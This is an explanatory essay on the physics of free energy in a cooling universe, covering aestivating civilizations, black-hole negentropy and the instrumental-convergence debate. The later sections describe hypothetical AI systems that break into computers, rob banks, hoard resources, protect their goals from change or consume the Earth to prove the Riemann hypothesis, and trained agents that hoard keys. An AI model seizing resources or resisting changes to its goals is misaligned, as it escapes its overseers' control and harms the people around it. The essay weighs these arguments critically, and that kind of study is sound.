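Their explanation assumes that some civilizations matured long before ours, and that they can expand over large volumes of space, coordinate well enough to stick to a plan, and hold their territory against others. At least some of them must also choose to aestivate, and must leave the universe looking almost untouched while they do. Sandberg and colleagues also assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and they use the amount of computing a civilization can do as a stand-in for the value it can create. Even an impatient civilization could wait, because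 if it can pause itself, it would experience the wait as an instant.

The background temperature halves each time distances in the universe double. Because the expansion is accelerating, the temperature falls roughly exponentially, but only to a limit. An accelerating universe has a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach us. The horizon itself gives off radiation at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and the background radiation will cool to that level in about 1.4 trillion years. That is 10³⁰ times colder than today, so a joule saved until then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. On that reckoning, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, would support more computing than the whole observable universe converted today.

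The usable gain is much smaller than 10³⁰, because a civilization's own activity warms it. One the size of a supercluster of galaxies, radiating from a sphere 160 million light years in radius, would reach 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin while using only one watt. At 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, it would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the entropy of one bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider a version that uses up its ordinary matter within 10³³ years, before protons might decay, and runs at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin. That is about 350,000 times colder than today's background, so the gain is still large. The version they call more realistic runs at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, where further cooling stops reducing memory errors because tunnelling becomes their main cause. It would gain a factor of about 270 million but take 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, so it depends on protons lasting far longer than anyone has shown they do.

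Sleeping aliens would also lose resources while they waited. A star radiates less than 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime, so starlight is a small loss, but only for a civilization able to convert the remaining mass into energy. Matter that drifts out of galaxies is lost permanently. Sandberg and colleagues therefore predict that sleeping aliens would interfere with processes that scatter matter. They concede that pulling galaxies together would be conspicuous and that astronomers see no sign of it.

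### The hidden assumption

Hanson had raised his objection with Sandberg before the paper existed. In June 2014, in *for the fermi paradox fans* (Sandberg 2014), Sandberg asked him how anyone could reversibly put an unwanted bit into the cosmic background, and said he suspected that making negentropy would take more free energy now than in the far future. Hanson answered that one swaps the unwanted bit for a known one from a store of negentropy, which works like a big memory full of zeros.

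In 2019 Bennett and colleagues, with Hanson among them, set out the objection as a model. They first summarized the case for waiting in their own words, and Sandberg confirmed that the summary was fair. The model has four parts:

- a tape of blank bits that slowly fills with random ones as a civilization corrects its errors
- a machine that erases the tape
- an endless bath whose temperature T falls over time
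- a reservoir that can supply a great deal of work but has too few internal states to absorb any noticeable entropy

When the machine erases N bits, their entropy can go only into the bath, so Landauer's limit applies and the reservoir must supply NkT ln 2 of work. Halving T doubles the number of bits the machine can erase with the reservoir's work. In this model, Sandberg and colleagues are right that the civilization should wait.

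The argument for waiting goes wrong in how it treats the reservoir. Real stores of energy can usually absorb entropy, and the universe is full of things that are out of equilibrium with one another. At fixed energy, a store's negentropy doesn't depend on the outside temperature, and one bit of it erases one bit of error whether it is used now or in a trillion years.

For example, an engine running between the two insulated tanks of water, one near boiling and the other near freezing, can drive the erasing machine, which puts the entropy of the bits into the colder tank. The machine can run until both tanks reach 50 °C, after about 10²⁸ erasures. Connecting the tanks with a copper bar would have created the same amount of entropy without erasing any bits.

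Erasing these bits early does not use up anything that would have been worth more later. If the owner eventually runs an engine between the tanks and the cosmic background, the tanks at 50 °C will support exactly 10²⁸ fewer erasures than they would have at their original temperatures, one for each bit erased early, however cold the background has become. If the owner had instead put the same 10²⁸ bits into a background at 3 kelvin, this would have taken about 300,000 joules of work, enough to erase ten times as many bits at 0.3 kelvin. Only this second way of acting early, in the words of Bennett and colleagues, "eats the seed corn".

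Hanson argued more simply in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that there is no penalty for using negentropy early. A commenter objected that real stores leak, so nobody can fully reverse an erasure. That is true, but a leaking store also loses negentropy while its owner sleeps, which is a reason to use it sooner. The same commenter noted that stars and other natural stores run down by themselves, so a civilization planning to sleep would first have to stop them.

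### When waiting does pay

Once everything a civilization owns has reached the same temperature, its stores can't absorb more entropy without gaining energy. The only resource it has left is the temperature difference between those stores and the background, which grows as the background cools.

Take a store with constant heat capacity C at temperature T_R, and a bath at temperature T. An ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of the heat leaving the store into work. This fraction shrinks as the store cools, so the total work comes from adding up C(1 − T/T_R) over every step down to T. With b for the initial ratio of store to bath temperature, that gives

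W = CT(b − 1 − ln b).

Dividing by kT ln 2, the work for each erasure, gives the number of bits:

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (b − 1 − ln b).

The first term, b, is all the energy in the store. The 1 is the energy left in the store when the engine stops, and ln b is the heat that must go into the bath to carry away the store's entropy.

For a store at 300 kelvin and a bath at 3 kelvin, b is 100 and the bracket comes to 94.4. If the bath is at 0.3 kelvin, b is 1,000 and the bracket comes to 992.1. With a heat capacity of one joule per kelvin, the store can power about 9.9 × 10²⁴ erasures in the first case and 1.04 × 10²⁶ in the second. Waiting for the bath's temperature to fall tenfold therefore multiplies the number of erasures by 10.5.

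Bennett and colleagues compare a patient civilization, which waits for the lowest temperature, with a greedy one, which uses every temperature difference as soon as it appears. The greedy one gains at first, but its store is then as cold as the bath. When the bath cools by a further small amount ΔT, the new difference is worth only about ½(ΔT/T)² in the units below. If each cooling step is a tenth the size, there are ten times as many steps, each worth a hundredth as much, so their total value approaches zero as the steps shrink.

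| Strategy as the bath cools from 3 K to 0.3 K | Bits erased, in units of C/(k ln 2) |
|---|---|
| Erase at 3 K, then follow the bath down continuously | 94.4 |
| Erase at 3 K, then once more at 0.3 K | 101.1 |
| Wait until 0.3 K | 992.1 |

More of Sandberg and colleagues' argument therefore holds than the title of Hanson's blog post suggests. The two tanks can absorb 10²⁸ bits on their own, but with a bath at 3 kelvin they could be used to erase about 9 × 10³¹. That figure assumes that the heat capacity of water stays constant down to 3 kelvin. It actually falls, which lowers the figure somewhat. The owner can erase about one part in 8,000 of that total without using the background as a heat sink, and can erase more bits with the remaining resource by waiting.

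Bennett and colleagues answer this too. The civilization can build a large insulated box in empty space and trap some of the background radiation inside. The box is a second bounded store, colder than the first, and an engine running between the two can drive the eraser. The civilization can reverse the process later and lose nothing, because the entropy stays in a box it controls. It can keep building boxes as long as it has matter for the walls, which can be made even from inert matter at a uniform temperature.

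The boxes would have to be enormous. Background radiation at 2.7 kelvin has an entropy of only about two billion bits per cubic metre. To absorb the 9 × 10³¹ bits from two tonnes of water without its temperature rising by more than about a quarter, a cubic box would need sides 35,000 kilometres long. Even walls as light as a single layer of graphene would weigh more than five million tonnes. Bigger boxes need less wall for each cubic metre, and if the sides were about 650 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, the walls would weigh no more than the water whose entropy the box could absorb. The idea therefore makes sense only for a civilization that already builds on that scale.

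Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting has no advantage for such a civilization until two conditions hold. The civilization must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop that matter from wasting negentropy, and the matter must have reached equilibrium with itself. Until then, the cooling of the universe gives the civilization an extra reason to take control of matter early, including matter with no negentropy of its own.

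They add that all of this applies beyond computing. A civilization that wanted to rearrange galaxies as works of art, and lost free energy only to friction, would face the same choice. Running slowly to reduce friction doesn't require starting late, and Hanson notes that a civilization would have to stay active anyway to watch for attackers.

They acknowledge that their model leaves out a good deal. The background exchanges heat more slowly as it thins, no insulation is perfect, and the number of photons within reach is finite. Even a tiny photon mass would matter, because typical photon energies at the final temperature are below 10⁻³³ electronvolts and experiments have ruled out only masses above 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts. They say such effects could make both sides' arguments irrelevant.

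Sandberg and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), Sandberg made Hanson's point that one can clear a bit by swapping it with a blank one from an empty memory, but added that memories fill up in practice. He still estimated how many bits could ever be erased in a region of space using the energy it contains. That estimate is sound only if the region has no other room for entropy.

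### Cooling without waste

Sandberg and colleagues also wrote that cooling is dissipative, because it requires work against a hot environment, and that the most efficient way to cool a computer is to connect it to the coldest natural heat bath. Bennett and colleagues reject both statements, arguing that cooling needs negentropy but doesn't have to destroy it.

The ideal engine between the two tanks delivered 33 million joules and left both at 46 °C. A charged battery could run the engine backwards, using 33 million joules to return one tank to near boiling and the other to near freezing. The battery's negentropy would then be in the temperature difference, and running the engine forwards would recharge the battery. But letting heat flow freely from a warm computer into a cold bath wastes the work an engine could have done.

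Heat leaking into a cold computer uses up free energy, as with the cold store in a warm warehouse, but insulation can reduce the leak in any era. A civilization that wants cold computers can therefore cool them itself without waiting for the universe to cool.

### The largest store

Dai and Hanson agreed from the start that black holes are the place to look for negentropy. The entropy of ordinary matter grows roughly in proportion to its mass, but the entropy of a black hole grows as the square of its mass. A black hole with the Sun's mass has about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits of entropy, some 10¹⁹ times as much as the Sun itself. Matter outside a black hole therefore has far less entropy than it could have.

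Sandberg and colleagues estimate the mass of the stars in a large supercluster at 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms. The table compares three ideal uses of that mass.

| Use of the stars in a supercluster | Bits it could absorb or erase |
|---|---|
| Convert them to work and erase against today's background | 10⁸⁵ |
| Do the same with a bath at 10⁻⁸ K | 3 × 10⁹³ |
| Assemble them reversibly into one black hole | 3 × 10¹⁰⁷ |

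The third figure is about 10²² times the first, and it doesn't depend on the temperature of the background. A civilization doesn't have to wait for a cold heat sink either, because a black hole of a billion solar masses is at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin today. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that such black holes will stay colder than the background for another 520 billion years.

The problem with using a black hole as a heat sink is speed. Dai calculated that a complete shell at 1 kelvin around a black hole with the Sun's mass would lose only 6.2 watts to it, which would carry away 6.5 × 10²³ bits a second. About 1,900 watts could erase bits at the same rate at room temperature (300 kelvin). But a black hole with the mass of the Milky Way would take 6.5 × 10⁴⁴ bits a second from a shell at 0.1 kelvin.

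Even this pace wastes nearly all of the hole's capacity. Each joule leaving a shell at 1 kelvin carries about 10²³ bits, but when it enters a hole at 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin, it raises the hole's entropy by nearly 2 × 10³⁰ bits. Over 99.9999 per cent of that increase is dissipation. A colder shell would waste less, but it would also radiate more slowly, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Moving closer to the hole doesn't help much because the hole looks hotter from near its horizon, as Dai pointed out when another member of the list raised the problem. In 2014 Hanson thought the main limit on when negentropy gets used would be the time it takes to build huge black holes and then draw on them.

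Because of the square law, civilizations can also gain by pooling their mass. If one has one unit of mass and another has two, they can make separate holes with one and four units of entropy, or a single hole with nine. Dai's 2009 LessWrong post *Fair Division of Black-Hole Negentropy* used the problem of sharing the extra four units to introduce cooperative game theory. A standard rule, the Shapley value, gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. Here the shares are three and six units, in proportion to the masses, so each civilization does better than it would alone. However, they have to trust one another with a single hole.

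The negentropy a black hole can provide grows with the square of its mass, which also strengthens the case for acting early. Accelerating expansion will carry most galaxies permanently out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization spreading at nearly the speed of light could send home about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, if it could use every kind of matter as fuel. Combined in one black hole, that mass would provide about seven million times as much negentropy as the supercluster's mass alone.

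### The entropy of the universe

In *Entropy in an Expanding Universe* (1982), the physicist Steven Frautschi considered how much of the total supply of negentropy has already gone. He looked at the region that light has had time to cross, which grows as the universe ages. The region's entropy rises, but its maximum possible entropy rises faster, mainly because it contains ever more matter that could in principle fall into a single black hole. The gap therefore widens, which is how order can develop in a universe that began close to thermal equilibrium.

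In *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (2010), Egan and Lineweaver estimated that the observable universe has roughly 10⁸¹ bits of entropy in its stars, 10⁹⁰ in the background radiation, and 4 × 10¹⁰⁴ in the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. Black holes account for nearly all of this entropy. They put the entropy of the cosmic horizon at about 4 × 10¹²² bits, which many physicists take as an upper limit on the entropy of anything inside it.

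The universe has used about one part in 10¹⁸ of the capacity set by that ceiling. Most of the rest is probably useless, because it belongs to a horizon that nobody can manipulate. Hanson also told Sandberg in 2014 that the maximum entropy of the matter in one place doesn't grow as the universe expands around it. The widening gap that Frautschi described helped galaxies form, but it gives no extra negentropy to a civilization with a fixed stock of matter.

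### Could a finite supply last for ever?

In *Time without end* (1979), Freeman Dyson argued that a finite amount of energy could support an endless series of thoughts. He assumed a universe that expands without accelerating, so that its temperature keeps falling towards zero. A creature that cools with it thinks more slowly, but the energy each thought takes falls in proportion to the temperature. Suppose the creature's first million thoughts use one joule, and its temperature halves before each further million. The second million use half a joule, the third a quarter, and so on, so the total never exceeds two joules however many thoughts it has.

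A cold creature has trouble getting rid of its heat, because as it gets colder, its ability to radiate falls faster than the heat it produces. Dyson proposed that the creature hibernate, staying awake for a shrinking share of the time and continuing to radiate while it sleeps. He calculated that a society as complex as humanity could live for ever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

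Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman disputed Dyson's hibernation scheme in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000), two years after astronomers found that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Acceleration puts most matter out of reach and sets a lowest temperature, so the energy needed for a thought stops falling. They also argued that the scheme would fail even without acceleration, because a hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy, and a system with a finite store of energy eventually runs out of lower quantum states to drop into. Dyson later answered that the quantum argument applies to digital life but not to life that stores information in continuous quantities, though his answer doesn't address the problem of the lowest temperature.

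The background temperature can halve only about a hundred times between today and its final value of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and then Dyson's series stops. At that temperature a joule could erase 4 × 10⁵² bits, but waiting longer would not reduce the energy needed to erase each bit. *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* likewise finds that the information available for processing in any connected region of finite size is finite. Reversible steps don't count against this limit, but repairs do, and Sandberg and colleagues accept that slow decay will force any civilization to keep making repairs until its energy runs out.

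## Does needing some free energy mean wanting as much as possible?

A civilization that wants to last as long as possible, and needs energy for every repair, has a clear reason to gather all the free energy it can reach. Most goals are more modest. Someone who wants to build a bridge or prove a theorem needs some free energy, but it isn't obvious that they should want a galaxy's worth.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that powerful AI systems will want "space, time, free energy and matter", because more of these helps with almost any goal. His example is a chess-playing robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gave the robot the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would rather have resources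 early, to use them for longer and to keep rivals from getting them. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", and expects a system to act on them unless its goals explicitly oppose them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a similar case and paid more attention to the effort needed to acquire resources. He argued that, with mature technology, free energy and other basic resources could serve almost any goal. An AI could use them to think faster, make backups or build defences. Getting more would also take little effort, because one self-copying probe could gradually settle much of the observable universe after a single launch. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos to defend it and to work out better ways of running it.

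### Needing, having and getting

The conclusion that capable agents want as much free energy as they can get depends on four statements:

- Achieving the goal takes some free energy.
- Having more never leaves the agent worse off.
- Having more always improves its prospects.
- Getting more is worth what it costs.

Suppose a driver needs 60 litres of petrol to cross a desert. A hundred litres would be safer, in case she takes a wrong turn. A thousand litres in cans would slow the car and might catch fire. She could avoid those problems by leaving the extra cans at a depot, but they wouldn't help her once she had enough for every detour she might make. Even a useful spare can may not be worth a day's journey to fetch.

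Physics supports at most the claim that goals require some free energy, and the amount can be tiny, as with keeping an archive readable. Thermodynamics determines how much of one store of free energy can be converted into another, but not how much an agent gains from one more joule. Omohundro writes that more resources usually allow better outcomes, and infers directly from this that agents will try to acquire them, without weighing the drawbacks.

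One of his own principles limits the conclusion. He expects a rational system to divide its resources among its parts until one more unit would help the system equally in any of them. The same reasoning applies to gathering resources. A chess robot with plenty of electricity and a slow processor gains more from an hour spent improving the processor than from an hour spent collecting electricity. It will collect more electricity only if a shortage of it is limiting the robot's play.

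### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to express Omohundro's argument mathematically. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state, and an agent takes an action in each region at every step. The agent has a pool of resources, which can include machines and techniques as well as energy, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent picks the plan with the highest total score, which is the sum of its scores for each region's final state.

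A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. A "free lunch" needs no input.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, giving every possible state of it the same score, and that resources from a "cheap lunch" there would allow a plan elsewhere that beats anything the agent could do without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every best plan then takes resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. If the extra resources would make no difference, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove only that at least one best plan takes them, because taking them and leaving them score the same.

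Their example is a universe of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X, or it can use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1.

Suppose an agent cares about a region that holds 0000 and is indifferent to another that holds 1010. Using only its own region, it can burn two bits to flip the other two, which leaves it with two 1s. If it burns all four bits in the other region instead, it can flip all of its own and end with four 1s. Even if it lost one point for wrecking the other region, it would still score higher.

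The mathematics is easy, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and their conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. One is that resources "are never detrimental", because they only add to what the agent can do. In the model, unused resources stay in the pool and do no harm. But real stores can leak, explode or attract thieves, and a neighbour may see a growing stockpile as a threat.

The time spent gathering also doesn't matter, because the agent acts in every region at once, plans can run for any number of steps, and only the final state counts. A detour of a billion steps to collect fuel doesn't make the result any worse, whereas a doctor with a patient to save today couldn't ignore the delay.

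Benson-Tilsen and Soares's definition of a cheap lunch requires the region to return everything it takes at every step. They offer solar panels as an example, since panels take energy to make and later return it. But a new panel needs time to return that energy, so it meets the definition only if building the panel and recovering the energy count as a single step. An agent that needs its energy in the meantime may have to do without the panel.

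Most important, the theorem assumes that extra resources allow a better result, so it cannot also be evidence that they do. If the agent with 0000 wants just a single 1, it can burn one of its own bits and flip another. It then has no need to take anything from the region next door, although its goal doesn't rule that out. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent takes something from the region. The agent in the example takes everything there because it always wants another 1.

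Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer an argument they attribute to Tipler, that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would simply leave humanity alone. They reply that an agent with an endless use for resources will take the nearby ones as well as the distant ones, unless taking the nearby ones uses up more than it gains. They doubt that it would, because a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things. By those figures, the living things on the land hold only as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so an agent with long-term plans would want the land more than the plants on it.

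Trade works the same way in the model. An agent cooperates with its neighbours as long as cooperating yields more than taking what they have.

### How much insurance is enough?

Bostrom argues in a footnote that even a goal that seems to need only a little wire, such as "make 32 paperclips", could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. After making the paperclips, the agent could use more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but an agent with no better option would keep checking, provided that acquiring resources had no significant downside for it.

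How much an agent buys when energy does cost something depends on how quickly the remaining risk falls. Let success be worth 1, and let energy cost c per unit on the same scale. Suppose that using an amount E of free energy leaves a chance exp(−E/E₀) of failure, where E₀ is the amount that divides the risk by about 2.7. The agent should make

exp(−E/E₀) + cE

as small as it can. One more unit stops being worthwhile when the risk it removes, exp(−E/E₀)/E₀, has fallen to c. The best amount is therefore

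E = E₀ ln(1/(cE₀)).

Suppose instead that the risk falls only as E₀/E, so ten times the energy leaves a tenth of the risk. The best amount of energy is then √(E₀/c).

| Cost of one E₀, as a fraction of the value of success | Best amount if risk falls as exp(−E/E₀) | Best amount if risk falls as E₀/E |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 21 E₀ | 32,000 E₀ |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 69 E₀ | 10¹⁵ E₀ |
| 10⁻⁶⁰ | 138 E₀ | 10³⁰ E₀ |

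If E₀ is one kilowatt-hour and costs 10⁻³⁰ of what success is worth, the fast-falling risk calls for 69 kilowatt-hours, about what an electric car's battery holds. The slow-falling risk calls for as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in eight hours.

The argument still fails when risk falls fast, even if probes take as few resources as Bostrom suggests. At that price, an agent with 69 E₀ should give up at most one more E₀ to remove the remaining risk. So even a probe that removed all of it would be worth launching only if it used less than 70 kilowatt-hours. When risk falls slowly, the agent should be willing to use up to 2 × 10¹⁵ kilowatt-hours on the same probe.

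When an AI checks its paperclips, the chance of missing a fault usually falls fast as it adds checks. If each independent check misses a fault one time in a hundred, fifteen checks leave a chance of 10⁻³⁰. Extra copies of an archive protect against independent disasters in the same way. The danger from rivals may fall more slowly as the AI strengthens its defences. If attackers ten times as strong are only ten times as rare, each tenfold increase in the defender's strength removes only nine-tenths of the remaining danger. An AI that guards a single planet could then want a great deal of energy, as Bostrom says.

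Some risks don't fall at all. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent has misunderstood what counts as a paperclip, counting the paperclips again won't reduce that chance.

The cost in these formulas can include risk as well as the price of fuel. If gathering each E₀ carries a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident or a fight that ruins the plan, the cost per E₀ is at least 10⁻⁹, however cheap the energy is. In the slow-falling case, this reduces the amount worth gathering from 10¹⁵ E₀ to 32,000 E₀.

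In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that makes success more likely promotes a goal, then in the paperclip example the hundredth check promotes it, even if the check raises the chance of success by only one part in 10¹⁹⁸. But it doesn't follow that an agent has enough reason to carry out the check.

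A limited goal doesn't guarantee limited use of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss Herbert Simon's idea of an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, instead of looking for the best. They note that building a second, powerful agent that does maximize is a good enough plan for almost any goal. The first agent has no special reason to choose that plan and no reason to avoid it.

The case for acquiring more is much stronger for goals without a limit. However many joules it already has, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible gains from another one whenever it can make more paperclips with that joule than it gives up to get it. Such an agent may also have reason to take control of matter early, before the matter's negentropy is lost. Caring less about the future makes little difference, as Bostrom explains in another footnote. If the agent values everything in the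 distant future at a millionth of its present worth, that discount applies equally to the resources used to launch a probe at that time and to the benefit of launching it, so a launch that would be worth making today would still be worth making then.

Omohundro's chess robot belongs here too, because its goal is to win as many games as possible. A robot whose goal was to win one particular tournament would be much closer to the paperclip counter.

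### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help with a goal to what an agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument that AI will be catastrophic must also show that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue similarly in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people in other countries.

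Benson-Tilsen and Soares can accept all this. Their theorem doesn't apply when an agent would lose more in a region than it could gain elsewhere, so the disagreement is about the size of those losses and gains. If an agent's gains grow with every joule, enough energy will outweigh any fixed scruple. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping" and asks why anyone should expect developers to build and release such an agent. But an agent that only has to count 32 paperclips, and has already used 69 E₀, has only 10⁻³⁰ of its goal's value left to gain, so even the slightest concern for anyone else would stop it.

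Developers might accidentally produce such an agent by rewarding a crude stand-in for what they wanted. Thorstad replies that language models already interpret instructions well enough to make this unlikely on a catastrophic scale. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognize the crude reading and explain what is wrong with it. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do over months of unsupervised work with access to real laboratories.

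### Would a random goal favour more?

Testing a claim about "almost any" goal requires some way of counting goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow chooses an agent's desires at random and works out which choices those desires would favour.

 

Gallow finds that random desires do produce some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping the desires the agent already has. The paperclip counter uses its extra energy to leave less to chance. But Gallow doesn't think that seeking power in general is among these biases. He notes that someone could define power so that it always helps, but only by leaving out its downsides: "Cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable".

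In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to keep what is right in the idea. He describes an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from it. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some sacrifice or risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can expand an agent's options in this way, though he admits that this idealizes them a good deal.

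Free energy fits the description only roughly, since it can't replace missing ore or make signals travel faster than light. Getting it also requires giving up something else, such as time. Tarsney himself says real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one option rarely includes everything another offers.

He also proves that when neither option includes the other, no measure of power can always predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one to a probability of ½, leaving the rest at ⅙ each. Which option gives the agent more power depends on its goal. If it wants to avoid one outcome and likes the others equally, it should choose the first option, because the second leaves a ⅙ chance of the outcome it wants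 to avoid. If it cares only about getting one particular outcome, it should choose the second, which makes that outcome ½ likely instead of ⅓.

The result matters less when the prize is nearly total control. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do well whatever it wanted. Tarsney expects most agents to find that tempting unless the price is very high or their prospects are already very good. In a world of many well-matched agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life, he thinks the argument may predict little. (Competition might still favour whichever agents gather the most, whatever they want it for.)

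One agent's power doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Free energy is harder to share, because a joule one agent uses up is no longer available to anyone.

Saving free energy for later also requires an agent to expect that it will still want the same thing then. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue it, because it no longer has that goal. Their paper is about preserving goals rather than gathering resources, but if they are right, an agent that might change its mind has less reason to stockpile. A reader replied on LessWrong that developers will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values, since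 people are roughly like that. Such an AI would want to protect both its goals and the free energy it has saved.

### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. The hypothesis is a mathematical conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. In the version in LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine converts the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

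On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the work as patient prompting of an unreleased model, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report of months of expert guidance. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the timeline of advances in Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November.

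The work was done without dismantling the Earth. Even if it had used a full gigawatt for six months, the total would be 1.6 × 10¹⁶ joules, which the Earth absorbs from the Sun in about an eighth of a second. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take more than 10¹⁶ times as much energy, so doing that to get resources would have been an extremely wasteful way to reach the goal.

Minsky's machine could not have known that in advance. A week earlier, forecasters still expected the proof around 2035, according to a post by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of failure may fall slowly as effort grows, in which case an agent wants enormous reserves. But the formulas above assume that the agent buys all its energy at the start. A machine that can buy more as it goes will stop when it finds a proof, so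 it needs a huge stockpile only if it has a deadline or expects the supply to run out.

Bostrom's machine would carry on checking even then. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the proof's code and that several independent programs verified it. If each program had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing an error, and their faults were independent, the chance that ten programs all missed it would be 10⁻³⁰. More computing would not have revealed a mistake in the formal statement of the hypothesis, so experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. The communities declared "full confidence" one day after the release.

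None of this tests what Minsky's machine would do. That machine had one goal, no supervisor and the ability to take whatever it wanted, whereas Claude worked with a mathematician who steered it, on hardware that other people supplied. The proof shows that a system can solve the problem without seizing resources, but not that every system able to solve it would avoid seizing them.

People have drawn opposite lessons from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", because he expects the same methods to work on anything that can be tested, including the improvement of AI. The proof is good evidence for his worry, which is about AI's abilities. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, stresses that a system did superhuman research without having broad desires to act in the world. A commenter replied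 that the kind of alignment Claude has will fail the first time a superintelligence is strongly motivated to see it fail. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, argues that skill at proofs may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case the proof is weak evidence about agents that manage physical resources.

### Collecting keys

In a more direct test, researchers would give an agent a limited task, let it take extra resources for a known penalty, and record whether it stops taking them. Some simple trained systems have gathered more than they could use. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys. In a setting with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then cut them down so fast in a new environment that none were left.

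Both systems kept gathering where it no longer helped because training had rewarded it, and neither needed to work out that more resources would serve its goal. Thorstad thinks such failures become less likely as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations, and he notes that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. But the formulas for the paperclip counter don't apply to an agent that has come to want keys for their own sake. Another key is always worth something to that agent, so it never reaches a point where the remaining risk is too small to bother with.

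## Is energy the master resource of an economy?

Stored free energy helps an agent only if the agent can turn it into something else, such as steel, food or computing. People make such exchanges at rates given by prices. If free energy were a single currency for all physical means, an economy with enough of it would never run short of anything else for long, and a good's price would depend mainly on the free energy needed to obtain it.

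Two economists who put energy or entropy at the centre of their work made opposite forecasts. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen expected economic growth to use up the resources it depends on, while Julian Simon expected energy to keep other materials plentiful.

### Low entropy in, waste out

In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), Georgescu-Roegen described production as a physical process that turns low entropy, such as coal and rich copper ore, into high entropy, such as warm air, smoke and scattered scrap. According to *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019), a history of the dispute that followed, he called these resources scarce because the amount of low entropy around us keeps shrinking and because nobody can use the same low entropy twice.

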